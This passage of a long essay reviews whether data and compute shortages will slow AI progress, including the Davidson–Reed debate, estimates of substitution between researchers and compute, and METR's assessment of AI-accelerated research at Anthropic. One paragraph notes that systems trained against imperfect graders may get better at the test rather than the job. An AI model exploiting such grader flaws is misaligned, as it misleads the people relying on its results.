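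Chai and Xiong disagree with part of this law. They found that repeated tokens gain value as the amount of text per parameter rises, while Qin and colleagues found that they lose value. Chai and Xiong attribute the difference to Qin and colleagues' method of calculating η from a fitted curve, which turns small errors in the loss into large errors in η. When Chai and Xiong applied this method to their own data, the upward trend disappeared, and it came back when they used measured losses. Their direct comparisons seem more trustworthy, but they used one fixed training recipe, while Qin and colleagues adjusted theirs. Both groups agree that, on a fixed body of text, larger models gain less from repetition.

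Paraphrasing can also bring in outside data through the model that writes the paraphrases. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 32 paraphrases of each document in a collection of 200 million tokens. Training on the originals and the paraphrases worked as well as training on 1.48 times as much original text. Having the model insert explanations between the parts of each document raised this figure to 1.80. But the model that wrote the new text, Llama 3.1 8B, had itself been trained on far more than 200 million tokens. Kim and colleagues argue that the benefit doesn't come only from Llama's knowledge, since more capable models gained more from training on the new text, but they lacked the resources to check this by training a good enough writing model on the same small collection.

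### Games and tasks with a checker

Computing power can produce useful new data when something other than the model determines whether an answer is right. Games are the classic case because the rules determine who has won.

In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without any human games. It began by playing almost at random. For each move, a neural network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win, and a search program used these estimates to look ahead. The search usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. After each game, AlphaZero trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the final result. The improved network made the search stronger in later games.

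AlphaZero became stronger than the best existing chess program in about four hours. It wasn't sample-efficient, since it played 44 million games during its full training, which would take a person about 5,000 years at one game an hour without sleep. But generating the games required only compute, so AlphaZero didn't need to learn much from each one. As with the ciphers discussed earlier, the answer was already determined, because the rules of chess determine which moves win, and self-play is a way of extracting it.

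Similarly, in mathematics and programming, a program can compare a numerical answer with the correct one, run code against tests or check a proof in Lean. In reinforcement learning with such a checker, a model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it trained this way without showing it any worked solutions. Its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

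A checker can only pick out correct answers that the model has already produced. A model that solves a problem once in every 100 tries will produce about five correct solutions to learn from in 500 tries, but a model that never solves it will produce none. R1-Zero started from a model that had already been trained on trillions of tokens of human writing, which is why some of its early attempts were right. People had also written its training problems. *Absolute Zero* (Andrew Zhao and colleagues, May 2025) removed the need for human-written problems by having a model invent its own programming tasks and using an ordinary code interpreter to check the answers. The model did better on a mix of coding and mathematics tests than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of human-chosen examples, though it too began as a pre-trained language model.

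By 2026 AI companies were applying the same approach to many other tasks by building reinforcement learning environments, simulated settings in which a model can act and receive a score. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that the companies' spending on outside data has reached billions of dollars a year, and that by some guesses they also use around 20% of their compute to generate data. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds these environments, told the news site that a lack of human experts holds the work back. For one project he needs people who are very good at attacking AI models to test their defences, and the number he can hire is limited.

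The less a task resembles chess, the harder it is to build a reliable way to check the results. Self-driving cars also improve through repeated practice, but their progress has taken decades instead of hours. Transformer cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor on why. A car company can't let its cars crash 44 million times, and a simulator contains only the kinds of traffic its makers thought to include.

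### Quantity, quality and coverage

Whether these limits will slow AI development is disputed. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, thinks they will slow it but not stop it. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026), he considers a future in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI software inside a data centre. An intelligence explosion would follow if each improvement then came sooner than the last. He distinguishes shortages of data quantity (more of the same), data quality (better examples of skills the data already covers) and data coverage (skills the data doesn't show, such as operating a particular factory machine).

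Davidson expects the quantity of data to matter least during the explosion. Forecasts of the explosion assume that researchers will keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute and less data, so by definition the progress they describe doesn't require ever more data. (He treats the compute needed for experiments as a separate problem.) His argument depends on how much of the past improvement came from better learning methods. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, published an essay in May, *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), that attributes most of it to better data. Davidson accepts that a large part of it may have come from better data, and says it is unclear how much more sample-efficient the training of language models has become. The fivefold gain that Kim and colleagues projected comes from better methods, but it is small next to the gap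 between models and children, which is at least ten-thousandfold.

Davidson takes data quality more seriously. Companies now improve their data by filtering out bad text and paying experts, such as former investment bankers, to demonstrate their work. Once AI systems are better than the experts, they will have no one to copy and will have to produce better examples themselves, by thinking for longer or setting themselves harder problems. Davidson thinks this is possible, since checking an answer is often easier than finding it, but he expects it to be slower.

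Davidson thinks progress would still accelerate because the lack of experts would lengthen every step by about the same proportion. Suppose successive improvements would have taken 12 months, then 6, then 3. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each is still half as long as the one before. But if each step would have been 20% shorter than the last, and the factor by which the lack of experts lengthens it grows by 30% every time, each step takes 4% longer than the one before and there is no explosion. Davidson assumes that this factor stays about the same but gives no measurements to show it. It might grow, because checking answers could get harder as the problems do.

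### Learning a job that nobody has written down

Reed's main argument is that AI systems shut in a data centre could become excellent at AI research and still be unable to run a large company or design a useful military drone. His premise is that nobody gets good at most things without practice. This seems true of AI models, which do well at what their developers train them to do and can be surprisingly bad at everything else. Reed mentions a model that could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but lose at noughts and crosses. He also cites Mechanize, a company whose engineers typically spend a week building one training environment to fix one observed failure. If training on one task taught models much about others, he argues, companies wouldn't need to work like this.

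Davidson agrees that trained networks transfer badly, since a network trained on chess can't play Go. But he says that learning algorithms transfer very well, because the algorithm behind AlphaZero can learn either game. The transformer, designed for text, also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, and people now use it to study string theory. AI researchers in a data centre would therefore look for a better learning algorithm instead of trying to practise every job in advance. A system with that algorithm would need no more practice at a new job than a person does.

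These examples show that a learning algorithm can work on many subjects, but most don't show that it can do so with little data. When AlphaZero moved to Go, it had to play many millions of new games, and DeepMind had to give it the rules. Transformers needed large new collections of images and sounds. Humans are the only example on Davidson's list of a learner that is both general and efficient. Their example proves, as he points out, that such learning is possible, but it doesn't prove that AI systems would quickly discover how to do it.

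Reed's next premise is that most tasks leave no record that a model could learn from. Programmers leave their actual work behind as code, whereas managers and negotiators mostly leave descriptions of theirs. There is "no Github for closing a Series B", he writes (Github is a website where programmers store code, and a Series B is a round of investment in a start-up). Training a model on such descriptions is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Even a thousandfold improvement in sample efficiency wouldn't help, because there is no record of the work to learn from.

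Davidson's answer is to collect the data. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, AI developers would have about 300 years of experience of every job. That would be plenty for a system that learned as efficiently as a person. Many companies would refuse to share what makes them special, but he expects AI developers to offer them a lot of money, or a version of the AI that works only for them. He thinks that in competitive industries, a company that refused would soon lose to one that agreed. He guesses that AI would learn to do most of the work in such industries within a year of the explosion.

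This reply is largely a concession, because reasoning would help to acquire the missing data and reduce the amount required, but the recordings would still have to supply it. The remaining disagreement is about time. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and described what they were doing, it would take months to collect enough data to begin, and the first attempt wouldn't work. He thinks small delays like these could stretch the process by several years. Davidson expects faster progress largely because he assumes that the efficient learner will already exist when the cameras are switched on. With current methods, 300 years of video per job might be far too little.

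Reed also argues that AI systems couldn't fill the gap with simulations, partly because they couldn't tell whether they were improving. He points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a popular test of programming. A system that trains against an imperfect test may get better at the test and not at the job, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If graders make that many mistakes in programming, where checking is relatively easy, a simulated election campaign would be a much worse guide to winning a real one.

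Reed's more basic reason is that some of the data doesn't exist until somebody acts. Nobody can look up how customers will respond to a product that no one has sold, and the customers may not know either. Reed credits the idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets reveal knowledge scattered among millions of people. The question is undetermined, in the sense used earlier, however much computing power is available.

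Davidson would test the learning algorithm instead of simulating the market. Researchers could develop it on mathematics and programming, then see how well it learns computer games, accounting software and government IT systems, and finally try it on a few real jobs. If it coped with all of those, it would probably cope with customers too, because it could learn their reactions on the job instead of having to know them in advance. Reed doubts that anyone could choose the best learning algorithm without a realistic range of problems to try it on, and says that evolution had such a range. Davidson draws the opposite lesson from evolution, since people can learn accounting even though our ancestors never had to do it.

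Davidson has the stronger argument about ability. People succeed in new markets without seeing the data first, so a machine that learned as well as they do could too, and many copies could pool their experience. But this doesn't make customers respond any sooner. If it takes a season to find out whether a product sells, a very efficient learner needs fewer seasons, but still at least one.

Davidson also concedes that early in the explosion, AI systems that still learn inefficiently may understand their own inventions less well than they understood human ones. Today's models understand the transformer because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. No such material will exist when AI systems invent a replacement. They could write the tutorials themselves, but models often learn less from machine-written text than from text that includes some human writing.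 Davidson calls this disadvantage a "paradigm tax". He would be surprised if it and the shortage of expert examples together more than doubled the length of the explosion. He is less confident about the period before the explosion, when a lack of data on how people do AI research might significantly delay the automation of that research.

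## More thinking in place of costly experiments in AI research

Davidson's argument about data leaves out the computing power that AI researchers need for their experiments. If AI systems could do everything those researchers do, and a company could run as many of them as it liked with the same supply of chips for experiments, how much faster would its algorithms improve?

Researchers can rarely work out in advance whether a change to a model will help. Kim and colleagues, for example, trained models with different settings and found that their largest models needed more than 30 times the usual weight decay. Every such test uses chips and electricity, and testing a change on a model nearly as large as a company's best one costs nearly as much as training that model did. Money and equipment therefore limit how many tests researchers can run. A rich company can buy more chips, but it has to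 wait for manufacturers to make them and for data centres to house them.

Good researchers already save on large experiments by testing ideas on small models first and dropping the ones that do badly. People disagree about how much further this can go.

### Two elasticities from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between research compute and cognitive labour at leading AI companies. They collected figures for DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, which gave them 27 yearly observations. They then applied the method that economists use for factories:

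$$\ln\frac{K}{H}=\text{constant}+\sigma\ln\frac{w}{r}$$

The elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers was estimated at 2.58, which would make them good substitutes. The estimate uses each company's research compute, number of employees and average pay, along with the price of computing. If compute and researchers have equal weights in the production function, a hundred times as many researchers using the same chips would multiply total research effort by about 35.

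But the experiments that researchers need may grow along with the models. If a company's compute and the compute needed to train its largest model both grow tenfold, the company can run ten times as many experiments at the old size, but no more near-frontier experiments than before. Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with the number of near-frontier experiments in place of total research compute, and estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, any number of extra researchers would add nothing without more large experiments.

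Both results reflect the growing share of these companies' spending that went to compute over the decade. Compute and staff look like substitutes when compute is priced per unit, because a unit of computing was getting much cheaper relative to staff. They look like complements when it is priced per frontier-sized experiment, which was getting more expensive relative to staff because training runs grew faster than computing prices fell. The answer depends on whether research needs a certain amount of computing or a certain number of big experiments.

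Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. They have better data for total compute, but if that version were right, adding the size of training runs to the analysis shouldn't have changed σ, and σ changed enormously. For the frontier version, their only figure for research compute was a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year, which assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result.

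The other data is rough too, because the staff numbers include people who don't do research and much of the pay data comes from job adverts and salary websites. Another factor, such as better research tools, could also have raised both wages and the use of compute. Whitfill and Wu tried to correct for this by using only the variation in pay that local wages explain, and got estimates of 2.77 and 0.13.

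In their other checks, the frontier estimate never rose above zero. The estimate for total compute varied more. It fell to 1.49 when they used only the years from 2020, and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They describe all these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89, unlike 1.49, is below 1 and so implies a ceiling on research effort, at about 325 times the original level. A hundredfold increase in researchers would multiply the effort by only about 7.

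### When the loop would run away

The elasticity matters so much because AI researchers would be improving the software that they themselves run on. Whitfill and Wu write the rate at which algorithms improve as

$$\dot{A}=\theta A^{\phi}F(K,L)^{\lambda}$$

A is the quality of the algorithms, θ is a constant, and F is the research effort that compute K and labour L produce together. The exponent φ (phi) is below 1 if each proportional improvement is harder to find than the last, and λ (lambda) is below 1 if researchers working at the same time make each other less productive. Once AI does the research, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so L grows with A.

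If σ is above 1, progress explodes when φ + λ is greater than 1, which Whitfill and Wu think is possible. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of compute limits F, and progress explodes only if φ alone is greater than 1. In that case, ideas would get easier to find so quickly that a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

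When σ is exactly 1, compute imposes no ceiling, but an intelligence explosion is still harder to get because only labour's share of the research effort feeds back. If φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.75, they add up to 1.25. But if compute has a weight of two-thirds, labour contributes only a third of 0.75, or 0.25, so the total falls to 0.75 and progress slows down. Showing that compute imposes no ceiling therefore doesn't show that an intelligence explosion would happen.

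### How high the ceiling might be

A few months earlier, Davidson had argued for a high ceiling, or none, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he calls a rough research note. He was replying partly to Epoch AI, a research organisation that had used an elasticity of 0.7 taken from American manufacturing. With that elasticity and equal weights, unlimited researchers would speed up progress only five- or sixfold.

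Davidson thinks this is too low. After asking AI researchers what they would do with unlimited help, he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. The researchers could optimise every piece of software, design better experiments, run them on smaller models and stop each one as soon as the result was clear. A washing-machine factory has no close equivalent to running a smaller experiment, so he expects estimates from manufacturing to exaggerate the bottleneck in AI research.

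Those estimates also cover only the effect of having more workers, not cleverer ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. Their median answer was six times. The survey is small and the respondents were guessing about their own profession, but it suggests that looking only at the number of workers leaves out something important.

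He also argues that a fixed supply of chips doesn't mean a fixed number of experiments. When an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. (In principle, enough AI researchers could even do the arithmetic of a training run in their heads. Davidson offers this only as a toy example, and their heads would run on chips.)

A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments count, and that more efficient algorithms don't make more of these possible. Davidson answers that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips for the past ten years. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run must therefore have fallen, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. This is strong evidence against an elasticity of zero, at which no number of extra researchers could have made up for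 the missing experiments. It is weaker evidence against an elasticity of, say, 0.7, because the companies were also hiring quickly.

Davidson's best guess is that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1, though he reaches it mostly by working backwards from the ceilings he finds believable. He says the choice within this range makes little difference until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That threshold seems too high, because by the formula a thousandfold increase in labour already speeds up research about 10 times at σ = 0.83 and 32 times at σ = 1.

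He estimated a 10 to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which better software alone would improve AI as much within a year as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

Much of Davidson's case depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu allow for this with a factor x, which is 1,000 if a model a thousandth of the frontier size is as informative as a full-sized one. A constant x has no effect on σ. But AI researchers who were better than people at extrapolating from small models would raise x and so get more out of the same chips.

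Small experiments can mislead because some methods are scale-dependent, meaning their advantage grows with the size of the training run. For example, a method might cut the cost of training a frontier model eightfold, but its advantage might halve with every tenfold reduction in compute. At a thousandth of the frontier model's compute it would save nothing, and a researcher who tested it only at that scale would discard it. A better researcher would test it at several small scales and extrapolate the trend, which costs little but can go wrong.

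Such methods may account for much of the progress so far. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The improvements they found in small-scale tests and the published literature explained less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the gain they could explain came from the switch to the transformer, whose advantage over the older type of network grows with scale.

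Good extrapolation would help researchers find such methods, but a company whose training runs stopped growing would never reach the sizes at which the next methods become useful. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that this could greatly slow progress in algorithms. This limit also weakens his historical argument, because training runs kept growing throughout the decade he describes.

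### A million researchers at once

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard growth models overstate what an explosion in the number of researchers would achieve. Doubling every input to research may only produce the same discovery twice, which is worth no more than making it once, whereas a factory with doubled inputs can at least make twice as much of the same product. In those models, enough researchers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes. In reality, they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

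Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, sees two obstacles in AI research. One, which Amodei raised, is that some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but shortening each experiment requires faster chips or some other technical advance. The other obstacle is coordination, because a million agents are useful only if they try different things and learn from each other's results.

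He proposes treating the ability to divide up research as a separate input, which he calls parallelisation technology. Software that coordinates teams of agents is an example. If this technology improves as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual forecasts hold. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, the explosion is slower. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary growth, automation might make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

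Unlike people, AI agents can start with identical knowledge and share results without years of training, so Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many can usefully work together. But identical agents also tend to have identical blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. His argument is about the number of researchers, so it doesn't rule out a speed-up from AI researchers who are better than people at choosing what to try.

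Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, 2026) examines how the shape of an explosion also depends on the time it takes to get from one AI system to the improved system that replaces it. Growth can head towards infinity at a definite date only if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each replacement always took at least a month, progress could still be faster than exponential, but it couldn't become infinite.

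In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If each improvement in AI leads to only a sixth of another, the chain dies out after adding a fifth to the original gain, which is useful but not an explosion. Naam argues that ideas are getting harder to find and that companies need exponentially more resources just to maintain their pace. On September 27, he wrote that there was no sign of runaway acceleration and called for better data, some of which arrived within six weeks.

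### How much faster Anthropic's research has become

Between August and October 2026, a small team from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team examined internal data on models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

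The main public measure behind this is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The score has risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that without unreleased models, the recent gains could be a single jump followed by a return to the old pace.

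The factor of two is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the tests also have clear answers, which much real research doesn't. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the METR team found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The team saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part that matters most for the question of compute.

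Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how much faster researchers must have become. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute, so for better algorithms alone to double the overall pace, they must arrive more than twice as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two are equally important and σ is 1, research speeds up by only the square root of the increase in labour, so labour must have grown by a factor of 4 to 9. She raises this to about 10 because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

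Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits surprisingly well with the one Cotra describes, where each researcher would get as much done in a day as they otherwise would in ten or twelve. If the report is true, the change has been very rapid. Earlier in 2026, the post *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. That spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely.

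If Cotra is right, a shortage of compute is already limiting progress, since ten times the labour yields only twice the progress, but it hasn't stopped the acceleration. Davidson concludes that this rules out the strongest bottleneck views held by some economists, but not a bottleneck that starts to matter later, which he had always thought more likely. The formula supports this. At σ = 0.5 the speed-up has a ceiling of 2, so the upper part of Cotra's range would be impossible. A two- to threefold speed-up takes 4 to 12 times the labour at σ = 0.83, compared with 4 to 9 times at σ = 1. Nobody can measure researchers' productivity well enough to tell those two cases apart, although only σ = 0.83 implies a ceiling.

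All of this assumes that extra labour caused the speed-up, which two critics have challenged. After METR's report came out, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to be the cause. OpenAI introduced reasoning models that year, which developers train with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit a year later. METR's team agrees that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, but thinks that AI accounts for most of the acceleration now, for reasons that are redacted.

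The other challenge concerns compute directly. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but a company also uses compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers had become more productive would have a strong incentive to give them more compute to match. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

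$$(\text{labour})^{0.55}\times(\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

Doubling labour and compute together doubles progress, whereas doubling labour alone raises it by about 46%. When Tadepalli accounts for the extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. If he is right, Anthropic's experience is a poor test of what unlimited researchers could do with a fixed supply of chips, because its own supply grew.

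The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, largely accepted METR's estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it to calculate that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. A doubling would imply about the same figure if AI accounts for 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale ($2^{0.8}\approx1.74$). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speedup this large by November below 4%.

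They then estimated when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gave a date in 2027, and extending the speed-ups that staff report gave mid-2028. They also kept only the simulated futures from their existing model that matched a speed-up of 1.7 times. In half of those, AI reached this point by February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026 moved the dates later. They all now expect AI to reach this point in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

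These methods share a piece of evidence, METR's estimate, which was the biggest single influence on the forecasts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The straight extrapolations also assume that recent trends will continue, but they might not if compute becomes a tighter limit as labour grows. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and they say the modelling may contain errors, though probably none that would change the main conclusions. Davidson updated strongly towards early automation of AI research but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion. Even without an explosion, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

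### Experiments that could settle it

Whitfill and Wu plan to measure the elasticity with randomised trials. For example, a company could randomly assign different compute budgets to similar teams of researchers and count the useful improvements each team finds. If teams with a tenth of the compute did nearly as well, that would be evidence that researchers can make up for missing experiments by thinking harder. In all the historical data, companies gave their researchers more compute for reasons of their own, and random assignment would remove this problem. Experimenters could also vary the number of AI agents working with each budget to learn about the effects of very large amounts of labour.

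Researchers could also take improvements found on small models and check how many still work on models 10, 100 and 1,000 times larger. This would show how much a laboratory can save by running smaller experiments. A related test would measure the gains from better algorithms and better training data separately, since more researchers with the same chips may not be able to produce better data.

Trammell suggests testing the limits on parallel work with NanoGPT, a small language model that is cheap to train. Experimenters would ask larger and larger groups of AI agents to make its training more efficient within a fixed period, and find the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. They could then improve the software that coordinates the agents and see how much that size changes. The fixed period matters because progress would also slow over a longer one as the easy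 improvements ran out.

Experiments on small models reveal little about methods that help only at large scale, and testing such methods takes training runs close to the size of the largest ones. Only a few companies have enough chips for that, and any chips used for these tests would not be available to train their next models.

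## Ingenuity in place of money

Most researchers and companies have rivals who can outspend them. Some win anyway by getting more out of each dollar, and others persuade somebody else to pay.

### The Wright brothers and Samuel Langley

Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, had far more money for building an aeroplane than Wilbur and Orville Wright, who ran a bicycle shop in Ohio. Financial History (2017) reports that the US War Department advanced him $25,000 and promised another $25,000 if he made enough progress. By late 1900 he had a chief engineer, seven machinists and three carpenters. The Wrights spent about $1,000 of their own money up to their first powered flight.

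That figure leaves out the brothers' own labour. Langley's payroll, excluding the chief engineer, was $800 a month, or at most $80 for each machinist and carpenter. If each Wright had been paid $80 a month for four years, their total would have been just under $9,000, still less than a fifth of Langley's grant.

After flying unmanned models in 1896, Langley built a much larger version to carry a pilot. Invention & Technology's *The Feud Between The Wright Brothers & The Smithsonian* describes a control system so primitive that the pilot, Charles Manly, would have been little more than a passenger. A catapult on the roof of a houseboat launched the machine, so every trial risked the whole aircraft. Langley made two trials, one in October 1903 and one that December, nine days before the Wrights flew. Air & Space Forces Magazine recounts that in the second trial the machine flipped onto its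 back and fell into the Potomac, and Manly barely escaped.

They had started by reading. In 1899 Wilbur wrote to the Smithsonian for material on flight, and the brothers studied what it sent, including Langley's own writings, according to the FAA's *A Legacy of Greatness*. They first tested their idea for steering on a kite five feet across. Then they built gliders, but the 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from the standard formula:

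$$L=k\,S\,V^{2}\,C_L$$

L is lift, S is the wing's area and V is the air's speed. $C_L$ depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k is a constant for the pressure of moving air. Engineers had long used 0.005 for k, but the Wrights concluded that it was about 0.0033, which explained the loss of a third of the lift. The remaining factor of two had to come from $C_L$, which they had taken from another inventor's tables for a different wing. They could work out by reasoning that this value was wrong for their glider, but not what the right value was.

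In late 1901 the Wright brothers built a wind tunnel from a wooden box and a fan, and tested up to 200 miniature wings in about two months. Their measuring balance, made from hacksaw blades and bicycle spokes, compared each wing's lift with the push of the same wind on flat plates. Both forces are proportional to $kV^2$, so this term cancels out, and the brothers could find the lift coefficient $C_L$ without accurate values for the air-pressure coefficient $k$ or the wind speed $V$. This reasoning let them get accurate enough results from a very cheap instrument.

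The Wright brothers' 1902 glider flew much as their measurements predicted, and they made hundreds of flights in it. They also used the data to design propellers so efficient that a 12-horsepower engine was enough, while Langley's engine produced 52.

The Wrights saved money by finding cheap measurements that could replace expensive trials. They still needed those measurements, and they needed many glides to learn to fly. They are also a single case, chosen because they succeeded, and plenty of other inventors with clever ideas and little money failed.

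### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model that roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, gives V3 94.1 and GPT-4o 95.5 on a combined score for that period. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

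The figure covers only the official training run. According to the report, it excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and prices the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them only for the hours of that run. At roughly $30,000 each, buying the cluster's 2,048 chips would have cost about $60 million.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open American model, argues against single cost figures of this kind. By the same method, its own 32-billion-parameter model would cost $2.75 million, but that leaves out the time the developers spent on evaluations, unstable hardware and repeated runs to find good settings. One such search used 1,024 chips for 36 hours, which would add about $74,000 at the same rental rate. That is a small addition, but the search was for one setting in a recipe that already worked, and inventing the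 recipe costs more.

DeepSeek did save on the training run itself. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse and took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, 11 times as many as V3. Most of the difference comes from V3's design as a mixture of experts, a network divided into parts of which only a few work on any one token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, whereas Llama uses all 405 billion. The two companies trained on similar amounts of text, so Llama needed about 11 times as much computation (405/37).

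*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from standard formulas, which give about 2.5 million chip-hours for V3. DeepSeek had found a design that needed less compute within the known scaling laws. The choice of design still matters a lot. A table of published training costs in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists about 6 million chip-hours for Apertus, a Swiss model that uses all 70 billion of its parameters for every token. That is more than twice V3's total, for a model about a tenth of the size.

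DeepSeek is also a poor example of a company without money. It grew out of a hedge fund, and its chief executive has said that "money has never been the problem for us". In his view, the problem was American restrictions on exports of advanced chips. DeepSeek's engineers were trying to use fewer of these chips because they were hard to buy even with money.

Other developers have kept fairly close to the leaders. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap in ability was about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, put the gap at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably more accurate.

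Neither figure shows what a small budget can do, because some open-weight developers are large companies. Followers can also see which methods worked and skip many of the experiments that failed, as the Wrights could when they read Langley. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. If he is right, clever engineering has kept these developers competitive so far, but they will need revenue to continue.

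### When the money has to last

Long-Term Capital Management was a hedge fund with some of the most respected analysts in finance. Two of its partners, Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, shared the 1997 Nobel prize in economics. The fund looked for pairs of very similar bonds with slightly different prices. It bought the cheaper bond, bet against the more expensive one and waited for the prices to converge.

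The price differences were tiny, so the fund borrowed heavily to make a worthwhile profit from them. At the start of 1998 it had about $4.7 billion of its own capital and roughly $129 billion in assets. A 3.6% fall in the value of those assets, with no gains on its other bets, would have wiped it out. The partners thought the fund could operate safely with so little capital because their models showed that its many bets were unlikely to fail together. They were so confident that they had returned about $2.7 billion to investors at the end of 1997.

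In August 1998 Russia defaulted on some of its debt. Frightened investors wanted the safest and most easily sold bonds, which were the ones the fund had bet against. Price differences widened in many markets at once, and the fund lost 44% of its capital in a month. The partners asked investors for more money, but few agreed. In late September, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York urged banks and brokers to step in, and 14 of them put in about $3.6 billion in exchange for 90% of the fund.

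Many of the price differences later narrowed, and the rescuers got their money back with a modest profit. The fund had been right about many of its bets but couldn't afford to wait. If a position can lose a tenth of its value before it pays off, its owner needs reserves to cover that loss, even if the eventual profit is certain.

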